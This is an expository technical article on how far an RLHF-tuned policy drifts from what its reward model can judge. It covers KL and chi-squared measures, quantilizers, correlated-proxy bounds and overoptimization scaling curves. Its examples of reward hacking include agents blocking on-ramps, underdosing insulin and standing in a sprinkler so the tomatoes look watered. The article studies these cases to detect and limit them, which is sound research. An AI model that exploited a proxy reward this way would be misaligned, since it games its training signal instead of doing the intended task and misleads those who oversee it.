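# Measuring how far a fine-tuned policy has drifted from what its reward model can judge

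## How a tuned policy moves away from the data behind its reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on judgments about which of two responses is better. Developers use it for qualities that are hard to write down as a rule, such as helpfulness or tone. People, or other AI models, compare responses, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict those comparisons by giving each response a score. Further training then pushes the language model towards responses that score highly. The score is a proxy for the true reward, the quality that the judges were meant to assess. This proxy reward and the true reward can diverge once the language model writes responses unlike those the judges compared. Measures of drift quantify how far the language model has moved from those responses.

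### From pairwise judgments to a score

In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) divides the pipeline into three steps: training a language model to follow requests, collecting preferences and fitting a reward model to them, and optimizing the language model against the reward model. The language model from the first step is the reference policy. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for picking actions. Here, it is the model treated as a probability distribution over responses to each prompt.

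Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in a survey also called *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example of a judgment. Asked who the South African president is, one model answered Jacob Zuma, and another answered Cyril Ramaphosa and added that the information might be out of date. The annotator preferred the Ramaphosa answer. The record holds a prompt $x$, a winner $y_w$ and a loser $y_l$, but no score. To get from such records to scores, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Each response has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$, and the chance that a judge prefers one response to another depends only on the gap between their rewards:

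$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

A score gap of 0 means a 50% predicted chance of winning, a gap of 1 means 73%, and a gap of 2 means 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to minimize the average of $-\log \sigma(\text{gap})$ over the judged pairs. That loss is 0.31 when the winner leads by one point and 1.31 when it trails by one point, so the largest corrections come from pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order.

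Adding 50 points to the score of every response to a prompt leaves this loss unchanged, so only differences in score carry information, as Liu and colleagues note. The reward model is typically a language model with a small linear layer on top, which turns an internal vector (4,096 numbers in a 7-billion-parameter Llama model) into a single score. The loss includes only responses that a judge compared, but the model scores others too, so its score for an unfamiliar response is an extrapolation.

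### Why tuning changes the responses

During tuning, the policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm raises the probability of those that score above average. The usual objective is

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[r(x,y)] \;-\; \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference policy, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving away from it. Best-of-N sampling does something similar without touching the model's weights: draw $N$ responses from the reference policy and return the one with the highest score. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, show that it too can go wrong when $N$ is large.

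A policy can raise its average reward model score only by drifting from the reference policy, because a policy with the same distribution over responses would have the same average score. Optimization shifts probability toward responses that the reward model scores highly, either because they are good or because the reward model overrates them.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) reports an experiment in which researchers froze a trained reward model for an Atari game and trained a new agent against it from scratch. The agent's score from the reward model climbed while its real game score plummeted. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reproduce the effect in a small setup with a two-dimensional action space and a reward model that has only four hidden units. The reward model is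 accurate on samples from the starting policy, but its accuracy falls quickly as the policy moves, and true reward improves at first and then worsens. They attribute this to the shift in the policy's responses combined with a reward model that cannot match true reward everywhere. Under those conditions, the reward model that best fits the starting policy's responses is different from the one that best fits a later policy's, however many judgments are collected.

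With language models, *D2PO* (2024) tracked how often a fixed reward model agreed with the gold reward (a scoring rule or stronger model standing in for true reward) on pairs of the current policy's own responses. On most of its tasks, several of them small and synthetic, agreement fell during training, at times to about 50%, which is chance. Some of that fall may have occurred because the policy's responses grew more alike, which makes pairs harder to rank. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) gives somewhat better evidence that the shift matters, because it tested an intervention. It describes adapting the reward model to the latest policy's responses during tuning, after which true reward rose faster.

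### What "still reliable" can mean

A reward model can be reliable in the sense that its average error on the policy's responses is small. Huang, Block and colleagues use the expected squared difference between the learned and true rewards, with responses drawn from the reference policy. The question about drift is what happens to that average when the responses come from the tuned policy instead. (For a Bradley-Terry model, one has to remove the arbitrary offset for each prompt first.)

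A reward model can also be reliable in the sense of ranking the policy's responses correctly. Ranking accuracy is the share of response pairs that the reward model orders the same way as the true reward, and most reward-model benchmarks report some version of it.

Developers mostly want true reward to keep rising as proxy reward rises. When true reward stalls or falls while proxy reward rises, the result is called overoptimization. Lambert's chapter *Over Optimization* points out that this differs from ordinary overfitting. The policy has become better at earning the proxy reward on both old and new prompts, but a higher proxy reward no longer indicates progress toward the goal.

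A reward model can rank outputs accurately and still train a policy slowly. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) compressed a gold reward model's scores into a narrower range without changing their order. The compressed model ranked every pair correctly, but true reward rose much more slowly with it than with reward models that ranked only 59% to 66% of the policy's own pairs correctly. Policy gradients depend on differences in score, which were very small in the compressed model.

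Errors in a reward model can even help tuning. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, consider a case where the best response is worth 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and the rest −1. If the mediocre response starts out much more likely than the best one, training on the true reward concentrates probability on the mediocre response and stalls there. Wrongly scoring the mediocre response at −1 lets the policy move directly to the best one. In their language-model experiments with 13 reward models, ranking accuracy and several refinements of it correlated at less than 0.4, and sometimes negatively, with the gain in true reward, which was approximated with a gold reward model. Razin and colleagues add that accuracy still matters, since more accurate reward models are usually less open to exploitation when tuning runs long.

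A drift measure may therefore predict one of these properties and not another. For example, a bound on average error does not predict true reward. A claim that a measure "works" needs to specify the property it works for.

### Ratio-based measures

The standard measures start from the density ratio, the probability of a response under the tuned policy divided by its probability under a comparison distribution. With the reference policy as the comparison, write it $w(y) = \pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$. Three summaries of it recur:

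$$\mathrm{KL} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\ln w(y)], \qquad \chi^2 = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[w(y)] - 1, \qquad w_{\max} = \max_y w(y).$$

KL divergence, in nats, is the average log ratio over the policy's own responses. Chi-squared divergence is the average ratio over the same responses, minus one. In practice, one also averages both over prompts. The ratio for a single response is easy to compute because a language model assigns a probability to every token, and the log ratio is a sum over tokens. The maximum ratio is harder to compute because it is the largest ratio over all possible responses, which nobody can list in full.

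The logarithm accounts for most of the difference between KL and chi-squared. Before weighting by how often the response occurs, a ratio of 10,000 contributes 10,000 to the chi-squared average but only 9.2 to KL. In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) include a factor of one half in their chi-squared divergence, so their values are half those given here.

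### Drift from what?

Drift is usually measured from the reference policy, but the reward model learned from its own training distribution, the prompts and responses in the judged data. The two largely coincide if the judges compared responses sampled from the reference policy, as Huang, Zhan and colleagues assume. They often differ, for example when a developer downloads a public reward model or fits one to a dataset of other models' responses.

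A reward model can be much less accurate on a policy's outputs than on the dataset it was trained on, even before tuning begins. Razin and colleagues trained a reward model only on pairs from UltraFeedback, an existing preference dataset. It ranked 76.2% of that dataset's pairs correctly but only 58.7% of pairs from the initial policy. The initial policy was also the reference, so its KL divergence from the reference was zero. Distance from the training data explains only part of the 17.5-point gap, because the policy's pairs were also harder to rank. A reward model trained entirely on such pairs ranked only 66.0% of them correctly.

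For KL, the relation between the two distances is exact. Writing $\mu$ for the distribution of judged responses,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\mu) = \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\!\left[\ln \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}\right],$$

and the last term can be positive or negative. Suppose the reference policy writes short answers and the judges compared long ones. Tuning that lengthens the answers takes the policy away from the reference and towards the reward model's data. Developers measure from the reference anyway, largely because they can. They have its probabilities, whereas judged data collected from several models may come with no usable density.

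The reference policy for the KL penalty can also change during tuning. Ackermann and colleagues refit their reward model as they tune, reweighting the old judgments to suit the current policy. They then reset the penalty to measure from that policy, reasoning that the reward model is now accurate there. In their ablation on a summarization task, resetting the penalty while keeping the original reward model raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%. Refitting as well gave 68.6% after one refit and 71.7% after two. These are single runs, but much of the gain came from letting the policy move further from its original reference without updating the reward model.

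### Two drifts

The following example shows how the ratio measures can mislead. It assumes that the reference policy and the reward model's training distribution are the same, so the choice of comparison point does not matter.

In Drift A, the policy comes to use a harmless phrasing in every response, which the reference uses with probability 0.001. Nothing else changes, and the reward model is equally accurate on responses with and without the phrasing. Every response the policy now gives is 1,000 times more likely than before.

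In Drift B, the policy puts 1% of its probability on a group of outputs that has a one-in-a-million probability under the reference. The reward model overrates each output in this group by 100 points and scores all others correctly. The other 99% of responses occur in the same proportions relative to each other as under the reference.

| | Drift A | Drift B |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum ratio | 1,000 | 10,000 |
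| KL divergence | 6.91 nats | about 0.08 nats |
| Chi-squared divergence | 999 | about 100 |
| Change in average reward error | none | from 0.0001 points to 1 point |

Drift A, the harmless one, is more than 80 times as large as Drift B by KL and ten times as large by chi-squared. Only the maximum ratio is larger for Drift B. *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (2012) describes the family that connects these three measures. KL is the Rényi divergence of order 1, $\ln(1+\chi^2)$ is that of order 2, and $\ln w_{\max}$ is that of order infinity. Higher orders give more weight to the largest ratios. Drift A is 6.91 at every order because all of the policy's responses have the same ratio. Drift B rises from 0.08 at order 1 to 4.6 at order 2 and 9.2 at order infinity, overtaking Drift A at order 3.

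Here too, the different meanings of reliability give different answers. Suppose the overrated outputs are actually slightly worse than ordinary responses. The reward model then misranks only the pairs that contain exactly one of them, about 2% of the policy's pairs, which would barely change a benchmark score. Yet the proxy reward has risen by almost a point, and all of that gain is error, because the true reward has fallen slightly.

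Drift B can arise from standard ways of optimizing against a reward model. If ordinary responses all score about the same, the policy that maximizes the KL-penalized objective shows this drift when $\beta$ is about 10.9, and halving $\beta$ from there raises the overrated outputs from 1% of responses to 99%. Best-of-N with $N$ = 10,000 also produces drift B. Gradient training would reach it less easily. Ackermann and colleagues' longer summarization runs used 300,000 samples, in which a one-in-a-million output would probably not appear at its starting rate. Shang and colleagues prove for a simplified policy that, for a limited time, errors confined to sufficiently improbable outputs barely affect training. A real policy would more likely reach such outputs through more common ones with the same flaw.

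The maximum ratio ranks these two drifts correctly only because of the numbers chosen, so the example doesn't show that it is the right measure either. If the reference produced the harmless phrasing once in 100,000 responses instead of once in 1,000, Drift A would still do no harm, but its maximum ratio would be 100,000, ten times that of Drift B.

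## The case for density ratios as a worst-case guarantee

Usually nobody knows which responses a reward model overrates, so a developer can't measure drift by counting how often the policy produces them. But given the size of the reward model's errors on the comparison distribution, a density-ratio measure bounds how much worse the average error can get under the tuned policy, whichever responses the errors fall on.

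### The Cauchy-Schwarz bound

Write $e(y)$ for the reward model's error on a response (proxy reward minus true reward) and $\bar e$ for its average under the reference policy. Averaging over the tuned policy's responses is the same as averaging over the reference's responses with each one weighted by its ratio $w(y)$. The change in average error is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[e] - \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[e] = \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}\big[(w-1)(e-\bar e)\big].$$

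Subtracting $\bar e$ changes nothing, because $w-1$ averages to zero under the reference. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the product of the two root-mean-square values:

$$\big|\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[e] - \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[e]\big| \;\le\; \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[(w-1)^2]}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[(e-\bar e)^2]} \;=\; \sqrt{\chi^2 \cdot \mathrm{Var}_{\mathrm{ref}}(e)}.$$

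The last step holds because $\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[w^2]$ equals $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[w]$, so the mean square of $w-1$ is the chi-squared divergence.

In Drift B, errors of 100 points on one output in a million give an error variance of 0.01 under the reference. Chi-squared is about 100, so the bound is $\sqrt{0.01 \times 100} = 1.0$ point, and the average error does rise by one point. Drift A has the same error variance and a bound of $\sqrt{0.01 \times 999} = 3.16$ points, but its average error does not rise.

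That gap comes from what the developer doesn't know, not from slack in the inequality. Suppose the reward model had instead overrated every response containing the harmless phrasing by 3.16 points and scored all others correctly. Since the phrasing has probability 0.001 under the reference, the error variance would again be about 0.01, but Drift A would now raise the average error by 3.16 points. A developer who knows only the variance can't distinguish the two reward models. The same construction works for any policy, because an error proportional to $w-1$ reaches the bound exactly. A smaller bound therefore requires an assumption about where the errors are.

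KL divergence gives no such guarantee when only the variance of the reward model's errors is known. Suppose a group of outputs has a one-in-a-trillion probability under the reference, and the policy raises it to 0.39%. The KL divergence is 0.08 nats, the same as in Drift B. But with an error variance of 0.01, the reward model could overrate that group by 100,000 points, which would raise the average error by 390 points. KL does limit the rise if the range of the errors is known. If they span at most 100 points, a KL divergence of 0.08 nats limits the rise in average error to at most 20 points.

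### Knowing the size of the error

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, use the same inequality but measure drift from the reward model's training distribution. Their result bounds the average error itself:

$$\big|\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[e]\big| \;\le\; \sqrt{1+\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\mu)}\;\cdot\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[e^2]},$$

where $\mu$ is the distribution of judged prompts and responses, and $\pi$ here includes the prompts that the policy will face. The first factor is their coverage coefficient. It multiplies the root-mean-square error that the reward model already had on its own data.

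Including the prompts matters. Tang and colleagues show that the coefficient is at most the product of one factor for prompts and another for responses. Suppose medical questions make up 1% of the judged prompts and 20% of the prompts in use, with the mix otherwise unchanged. The prompt factor is then about 2.2, so the ceiling on the average error has more than doubled before any tuning begins. (The response factor takes the worst prompt, not the average one, which makes the product more cautious still.)

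The weak point of this approach is the other factor, the mean squared error. Tang and colleagues point out that it usually can't be determined from pairwise labels, because they carry no scores. Even if the true rewards were known, an estimate from a sample could be badly wrong. In Drift B, the entire error variance comes from outputs with a one-in-a-million probability. A developer who checked 100,000 reference responses would have about a 90% chance of seeing none of these outputs, and would then estimate the variance at zero and compute a bound of zero. Finite-sample guarantees generally deal with this by assuming that rewards lie in a fixed range, which limits how much an unseen group of outputs can contribute to the error.

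### Capping the ratio with a quantilizer

One can forbid large ratios instead of penalizing them. Jessica Taylor's quantilizer ranks the actions in some base distribution by expected utility, then picks at random from the top fraction $q$. *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of Taylor's work, suggests a base distribution that weights actions by how likely a human is to take them. The utility function then steers the system toward useful actions, while the base distribution keeps it away from bizarre ones.

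A quantilizer's density ratio is $1/q$ on the actions it might pick and zero on the rest. So for any nonnegative cost function, even an unknown one, its expected cost is at most $1/q$ times that of the base distribution. Picking from the top 10% multiplies the expected cost by at most 10, and picking from the top 1% by at most 100.

Taylor also showed that no other strategy with this guarantee achieves higher expected utility. If a strategy gave some action more than $1/q$ times its base probability, a cost that fell on that action alone would break the guarantee, so every strategy with the guarantee must stay within this cap. Expected utility is then highest when the highest-ranked actions get as much probability as the cap allows, which is what a quantilizer does. Best-of-N sampling also caps the ratio, at $N$, because it can return a response only if that response is among the $N$ draws,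 and this is at most $N$ times as likely as getting it in a single draw.

In both example drifts, the reward model overrates responses by 0.0001 points on average under the reference. Multiplying this average by Drift B's maximum ratio of 10,000 gives a bound of one point, which is again exactly right. Multiplying it by Drift A's maximum ratio of 1,000 gives 0.1 points, far below the 3.16 that chi-squared allowed. The cap gives a tighter bound on Drift A because it uses the average error instead of the variance, and an average of 0.0001 rules out the reward model that overrates the phrasing by 3.16 points. Whether the maximum ratio or chi-squared gives the tighter guarantee therefore depends partly on what one knows about the error.

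The guarantee covers only costs. *When to use quantilization*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says that in the original setting, everything missing from the explicit reward is zero or negative. It also suggests that the base distribution's expected cost might be low because people may forget to write some failures into a reward function, but they should not leave out mistakes that they often make themselves. If ordinary actions have large hidden benefits as well as large hidden costs, a quantilizer can multiply the costs and lose the benefits that offset them. MIRI lists this among the method's limits.

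The guarantee also weakens over repeated decisions. If a system picks from the top 12.5% of actions in each of two independent decisions, the cap is 8 for each decision but 64 for the pair. Over 20 such decisions, the cap exceeds a billion billion, which is too large to be useful.

### From a correlated proxy to a guaranteed gain

A bound on error still leaves open whether the true reward went up. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, give a condition under which it must have. They assume that the proxy and true rewards have a correlation $r$ above zero on the reference policy's behavior, and they allow the two to differ arbitrarily on behavior that the reference never shows. Let $g$ be the rise in average proxy reward from tuning, in standard deviations of the proxy reward under the reference. Then, in standard deviations of the true reward,

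$$\text{true gain} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\Big(g - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\Big),$$

provided that the policy never does anything to which the reference gives zero probability. The proof applies the Cauchy-Schwarz bound to one particular error: the standardized proxy reward minus $r$ times the standardized true reward. Its variance under the reference is $1-r^2$.

With a correlation of 0.9, a proxy gain of two standard deviations and a chi-squared of 9, the penalty term is $\sqrt{0.19 \times 9} = 1.31$, and the theorem guarantees a true gain of $(2-1.31)/0.9$, about 0.77 standard deviations. If chi-squared is 100 instead, the penalty term is 4.36 and the theorem no longer guarantees a gain. The true reward could have fallen by as much as 2.6 standard deviations.

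Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, sharpen the result by working out the worst true reward that is consistent with the correlation:

$$\text{true gain} \;\ge\; r\,g - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - g^2}.$$

Part of chi-squared comes from the proxy gain itself, and subtracting $g^2$ removes it. In the example with chi-squared of 9, this raises the guaranteed gain from 0.77 to 0.83. The refinement does not extend how far the policy can drift, though, because both versions of the guarantee reach zero when chi-squared equals $g^2/(1-r^2)$, or about 21 in this example.

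The theorem can guarantee improvement only when drift is small. Chi-squared divergence is at least $e^{\mathrm{KL}}-1$, because Rényi divergence rises with its order, so a policy at 10 nats of KL has a chi-squared of at least 22,025. If the correlation between proxy and true reward is 0.9, that policy would need a proxy gain of about 65 standard deviations before the theorem guaranteed any improvement. With a correlation of 0.99, it would still need 21. But if proxy scores follow a normal distribution under the reference policy, no policy at 10 nats can gain more than 4.5 standard deviations.

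Density ratios can overstate risk. Suppose the proxy and true rewards are jointly normal under the reference with a correlation of 0.9, and the policy maximizes the KL-penalized objective. At a KL divergence of 10 nats, its proxy reward has risen by 4.5 standard deviations and its true reward by 4.0, and both would still be rising at 20 nats. Because the theorem uses only the correlation and the chi-squared divergence, its bound at 10 nats permits a fall in true reward of more than 10,000 standard deviations. Along this path, it guarantees an increase in true reward only up to about 1.4 nats.

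For every correlation strictly between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct an environment in which some policy improves both rewards but the guarantee's lower bound is not positive for any policy. In that environment, a developer who accepted only certified improvements would have to keep the reference policy. The standard for success is also modest, because Laidlaw and colleagues count reward hacking as a fall in true reward below the reference policy's level. A policy can meet this standard while its true reward is well past its peak and falling.

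### Chi-squared penalties in five environments

To turn the theorem into a training method, Laidlaw and colleagues maximize the proxy reward minus a multiple of the square root of chi-squared. They tested this in five environments, each with a proxy that goes wrong under optimization:

- In a traffic simulator, the proxy is average speed and the true reward concerns commute times. Without a penalty, the policy has its cars block the on-ramps, which keeps highway traffic moving and strands everyone else.
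- In a pandemic simulator, the policy sets lockdown levels, and the proxy omits the political cost of some decisions.
- In a glucose simulator, the policy gives insulin to diabetic patients. The true reward is the patient's health, and the proxy puts weight on saving money.
- In the RLHF environment, a small reward model is the proxy and a larger one stands in for true reward.
- In a gridworld, a robot waters tomatoes, and the proxy also pays it for standing in a sprinkler from where all the tomatoes look watered.

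The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, using the best penalty strength for each method. Higher is better. The "actions" penalty compares the two policies' choices in each situation. The "visited states" penalty compares how often they reach each situation and take a given action there.

| | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | RLHF | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
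| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| KL, actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared, actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL, visited states | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | same as actions | 6.86 |
| Chi-squared, visited states | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | same as actions | 9.17 |
| Trained on true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | not run | 8.54 |

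Using a penalty matters more than which penalty is used. In RLHF, the policy trained without one scored 9.16, down from the reference's 16.37, while policies trained with either penalty scored above the reference. The evidence that chi-squared beats KL in RLHF is thin, because the gap is 0.13 and the KL result had a standard deviation of 0.27 across runs. Chi-squared was steadier, with a standard deviation of 0.07. In the other environments, chi-squared always did better than KL on visited states, but by a wide margin only in the gridworld. In a variant that compared states without actions, KL did better on the pandemic task, scoring −10.24 against −10.68.

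These experiments show that a well-chosen chi-squared penalty works, but not that the lower bound was positive when it did. Laidlaw and colleagues chose each penalty's strength by the true reward it produced, and Liu, Sun and Zheng object that a developer normally cannot observe that reward. The theorem itself prescribes a strength of $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ times the proxy's standard deviation. For RLHF, the search went down to 0.0001 standard deviations, which the theorem would prescribe only if the correlation were 0.999999995.

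### Similar actions, different states

In the glucose environment, the results depended heavily on whether the penalty applied to actions or to visited states, and hardly at all on whether it used KL or chi-squared. Penalizing actions gave no improvement over the reference policy with either divergence. Penalizing visited states with chi-squared achieved 86% of the improvement from training on the true reward.

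Small differences in action add up. The hacking policy gives slightly less insulin than the reference at each step, which saves money and barely changes the distribution of doses, but over time the patient's glucose moves far outside the healthy range. As a simplified example, suppose each dose is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 unit, the tuned policy lowers the average dose by 0.1 units, and neither policy corrects for earlier doses. The KL divergence between the two dose distributions is 0.005 nats at every step. After 1,000 steps, the total dose has shifted by 100 units, or 3.2 times its standard deviation, and the chi-squared divergence between the two distributions of totals is about 22,000.

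Laidlaw and colleagues prove that this is a general problem for penalties that compare action distributions, averaged over the steps. For any correlation below 1, any measure from the broad family that includes KL and chi-squared, and any increasing function used to scale it, there is an environment where a policy beats the reference on the penalized objective but earns less true reward. Their lower bound on true gain avoids this problem because it uses the occupancy measure, the discounted frequency with which a policy reaches each state and takes each action there.

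For a language model that gives a single response to a prompt, comparing actions is the same as comparing occupancy, because the prompt doesn't depend on the policy and the whole response is one action. The RLHF column therefore has only one result for each divergence. The two comparisons differ when a model holds a conversation over many turns or uses tools, since its early outputs then affect its later inputs.

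Occupancy is harder to measure than action probabilities because a model does not output how often it will reach a given state. Laidlaw and colleagues estimate the ratio with a discriminator, a second network trained to tell the tuned policy's states and actions from the reference's. Liu, Sun and Zheng found that the original training schedule gave this network too few updates, so it underestimated how unusual some states were. Training it more thoroughly significantly reduced the time policies spent on states and actions that the reference never visits. The guarantee does not apply there, because a correlation measured on the reference's behavior places no limit on how bad the true reward can be elsewhere.

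Estimating the density ratio remains difficult even with more training. The error bound that Liu, Sun and Zheng prove for the estimate shrinks, at best, with the fourth root of the sample size, so halving the bound takes at least 16 times as many samples. In the pandemic and glucose environments, their discriminator flagged no unvisited states for any policy, and they could not rule out that it had missed them. Their training method optimizes worst-case return, meaning the return under the worst reward that the correlation allows. It did better on that measure than Laidlaw and colleagues' method, but they describe it only as competitive on true reward.

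### Building chi-squared into preference training

Huang, Zhan and colleagues apply the same idea to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on judged pairs without fitting a separate reward model. DPO treats $\beta \ln w(y)$ as an implicit reward and fits it to the judgments. Their variant, chi-squared preference optimization, replaces $\ln w$ with $w + \ln w$. This one-line code change adds a chi-squared penalty to the KL penalty that DPO already contains.

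The extra term reduces how far a high score can move the policy. If rewards span a range $R$, the best policy under a KL penalty can have density ratios as large as about $e^{R/\beta}$. With the combined penalty, the largest ratio is roughly $1 + R/\beta$. For $R = 1$ and $\beta = 0.05$, these limits are about 485 million and 21.

An example from their paper shows why this helps. The reference policy gives a decent response, worth 0.5, half the time. Two rare responses, one worth 1 and the other 0, each have probability $1/(2n)$, where $n$ is the number of judged pairs. The remaining probability goes to a worthless filler response. With 1,000 pairs, there is about a 14% chance that neither rare response appears in the data. The fitted reward then has no basis for telling the two apart and may rank them the wrong way round.

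Suppose the reward model does overrate the worthless rare response. At a $\beta$ of 0.05, the KL-penalized policy gives that response 96% of its probability, while the policy with the combined penalty gives it 0.5%. Raising $\beta$ helps the KL policy until it moves too far back toward the reference and its filler. At its best setting, about 0.145, it scores 0.03 points lower than always giving the decent response would. The policy with the combined penalty at 0.05 falls short by less than 0.003. Both policies use the same wrong reward, so the whole difference comes from the penalty.

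The general guarantee concerns how well the trained policy does against any other policy one might name. With $\beta$ chosen to suit that comparison policy, the shortfall in true reward is at most a constant times

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+\chi^2(\pi^\star\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}{n}},$$

where $\pi^\star$ is the comparison policy. Its own drift sets the limit, so the trained policy is nearly as good as anything that the data cover well. For DPO, the corresponding guarantee depends on the worst-covered policy that training could have produced. The constant is large, since it grows exponentially with the range of rewards, as it does in earlier analyses based on the Bradley-Terry model. The proof also assumes that the policies available to training include the ideal one, which in this setting amounts to assuming that true reward lies in the reward class.

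Huang, Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that chi-squared is not the tightest measure of coverage. Some earlier methods, which they consider impractical or dependent on stronger assumptions, have guarantees with smaller coefficients that account for which policies or reward functions are possible. Their own techniques do not appear to extend to these coefficients.

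## KL divergence as a running gauge of overoptimization

KL divergence has no worst-case guarantee like the one for chi-squared unless one can bound the range of the reward model's errors. Researchers use it as a gauge because, in experiments where they could track a stand-in for true reward, the stand-in rose and then fell along a smooth curve as KL grew. The best-known curves are in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), and later experiments still follow its experimental design.

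### Curves from a gold reward model

Measuring overoptimization takes more human judgments than most researchers can afford, so Gao and colleagues used a gold reward model in place of human judges. This 6-billion-parameter model came from InstructGPT, OpenAI's project to make GPT-3 follow instructions. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. After holding back a tenth of the pairs for validation, they trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using either best-of-n sampling or proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm. The main PPO runs had no KL penalty, so KL was used only as a measurement.

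Write $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and set that policy's average gold reward to zero. The curves that fitted best were

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d),$$

with separate values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for each method. A larger $\alpha$ makes gold reward rise faster, and a larger $\beta$ makes it turn down sooner. For best-of-n, the peak comes at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, where the gain is $\alpha^2/4\beta$. Halving $\beta$ therefore doubles the gain at the peak and quadruples the KL at which it occurs.

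Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n$ = 1,000, or about 6 nats of KL divergence. They then ran best-of-$n$ up to $n$ = 60,000, or about 10 nats, and the formula predicted the new results well. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at zero, so it probably fails for very small drifts.

Both best-of-n coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the reward model's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, one value of $\alpha$ fit every size and only $\beta$ changed. With both methods, $\beta$ fell as reward models grew, so larger ones could withstand more optimization. More training data also helped, though the coefficients changed less regularly with it. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Policy size mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy started out better than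 the 1.2-billion-parameter one and so gained less, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL.

These curves are averages over many prompts, and the results for single prompts are much messier. One prompt asked what is full of holes but still holds water. With a 12-million-parameter proxy, best-of-10 picked a sponge, which the gold model scored at 0.48. Best-of-100 picked a tornado, at −0.34, and best-of-30,000 picked a pothole, which scored higher than the sponge, at 0.55. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up leaves out any gap between the gold labels and what people want.

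### Same KL, different amounts of optimization

Reinforcement learning required far more KL than best-of-n, both to reach its peak gold reward and to overoptimize beyond it. Best-of-n searches close to the initial policy, and its KL grows with the logarithm of $n$. In reinforcement learning, each update starts from the policy left by the previous one, and KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead of KL, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning still reached a higher peak.

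"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" concludes that KL gives clean trends within one method but should not be used to compare methods. It also points out that some changes to a policy raise KL without affecting either the proxy or the gold reward, while a very small, well-aimed change can alter the policy's behavior substantially. Drift A is an example of the first case and Drift B of the second.

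Gao and colleagues found that adding a KL penalty to PPO raised a policy's proxy reward at a given KL but did not change its gold reward, so the gap between the two widened. The penalty made training settle earlier, so its effect on gold reward was much like that of stopping the run early. They warn that this result could depend heavily on their training settings.

### The best-of-n formula

For best-of-n sampling, one can work out KL without running a model. Rank the reference policy's responses by score, and let $u$ be the share that score lower than a given response. That response wins if the other $n-1$ draws all score lower, so its density ratio is $nu^{n-1}$. Averaging the logarithm of this ratio over the winning responses gives

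$$\mathrm{KL} = \ln n + (n-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\ln u] = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n},$$

because $\ln u$ averages $-1/n$ for the best of $n$ draws.

The derivation assumes that no two draws tie. But language models can produce the same response twice, and *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that the formula is in general only an upper bound on the true KL. Suppose the reference gives the highest-scoring response a probability of 10%. As $n$ grows, the true KL approaches $\ln 10$, or 2.3 nats, while the formula gives 5.9 nats at $n$ = 1,000 and keeps rising.

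The formula does not depend on the reward model. If there are no ties, choosing the best of 100 responses gives exactly the same KL with a perfect reward model as with a useless one. KL measures only how strongly one has selected, so the quality of the selection criterion has to be measured separately.

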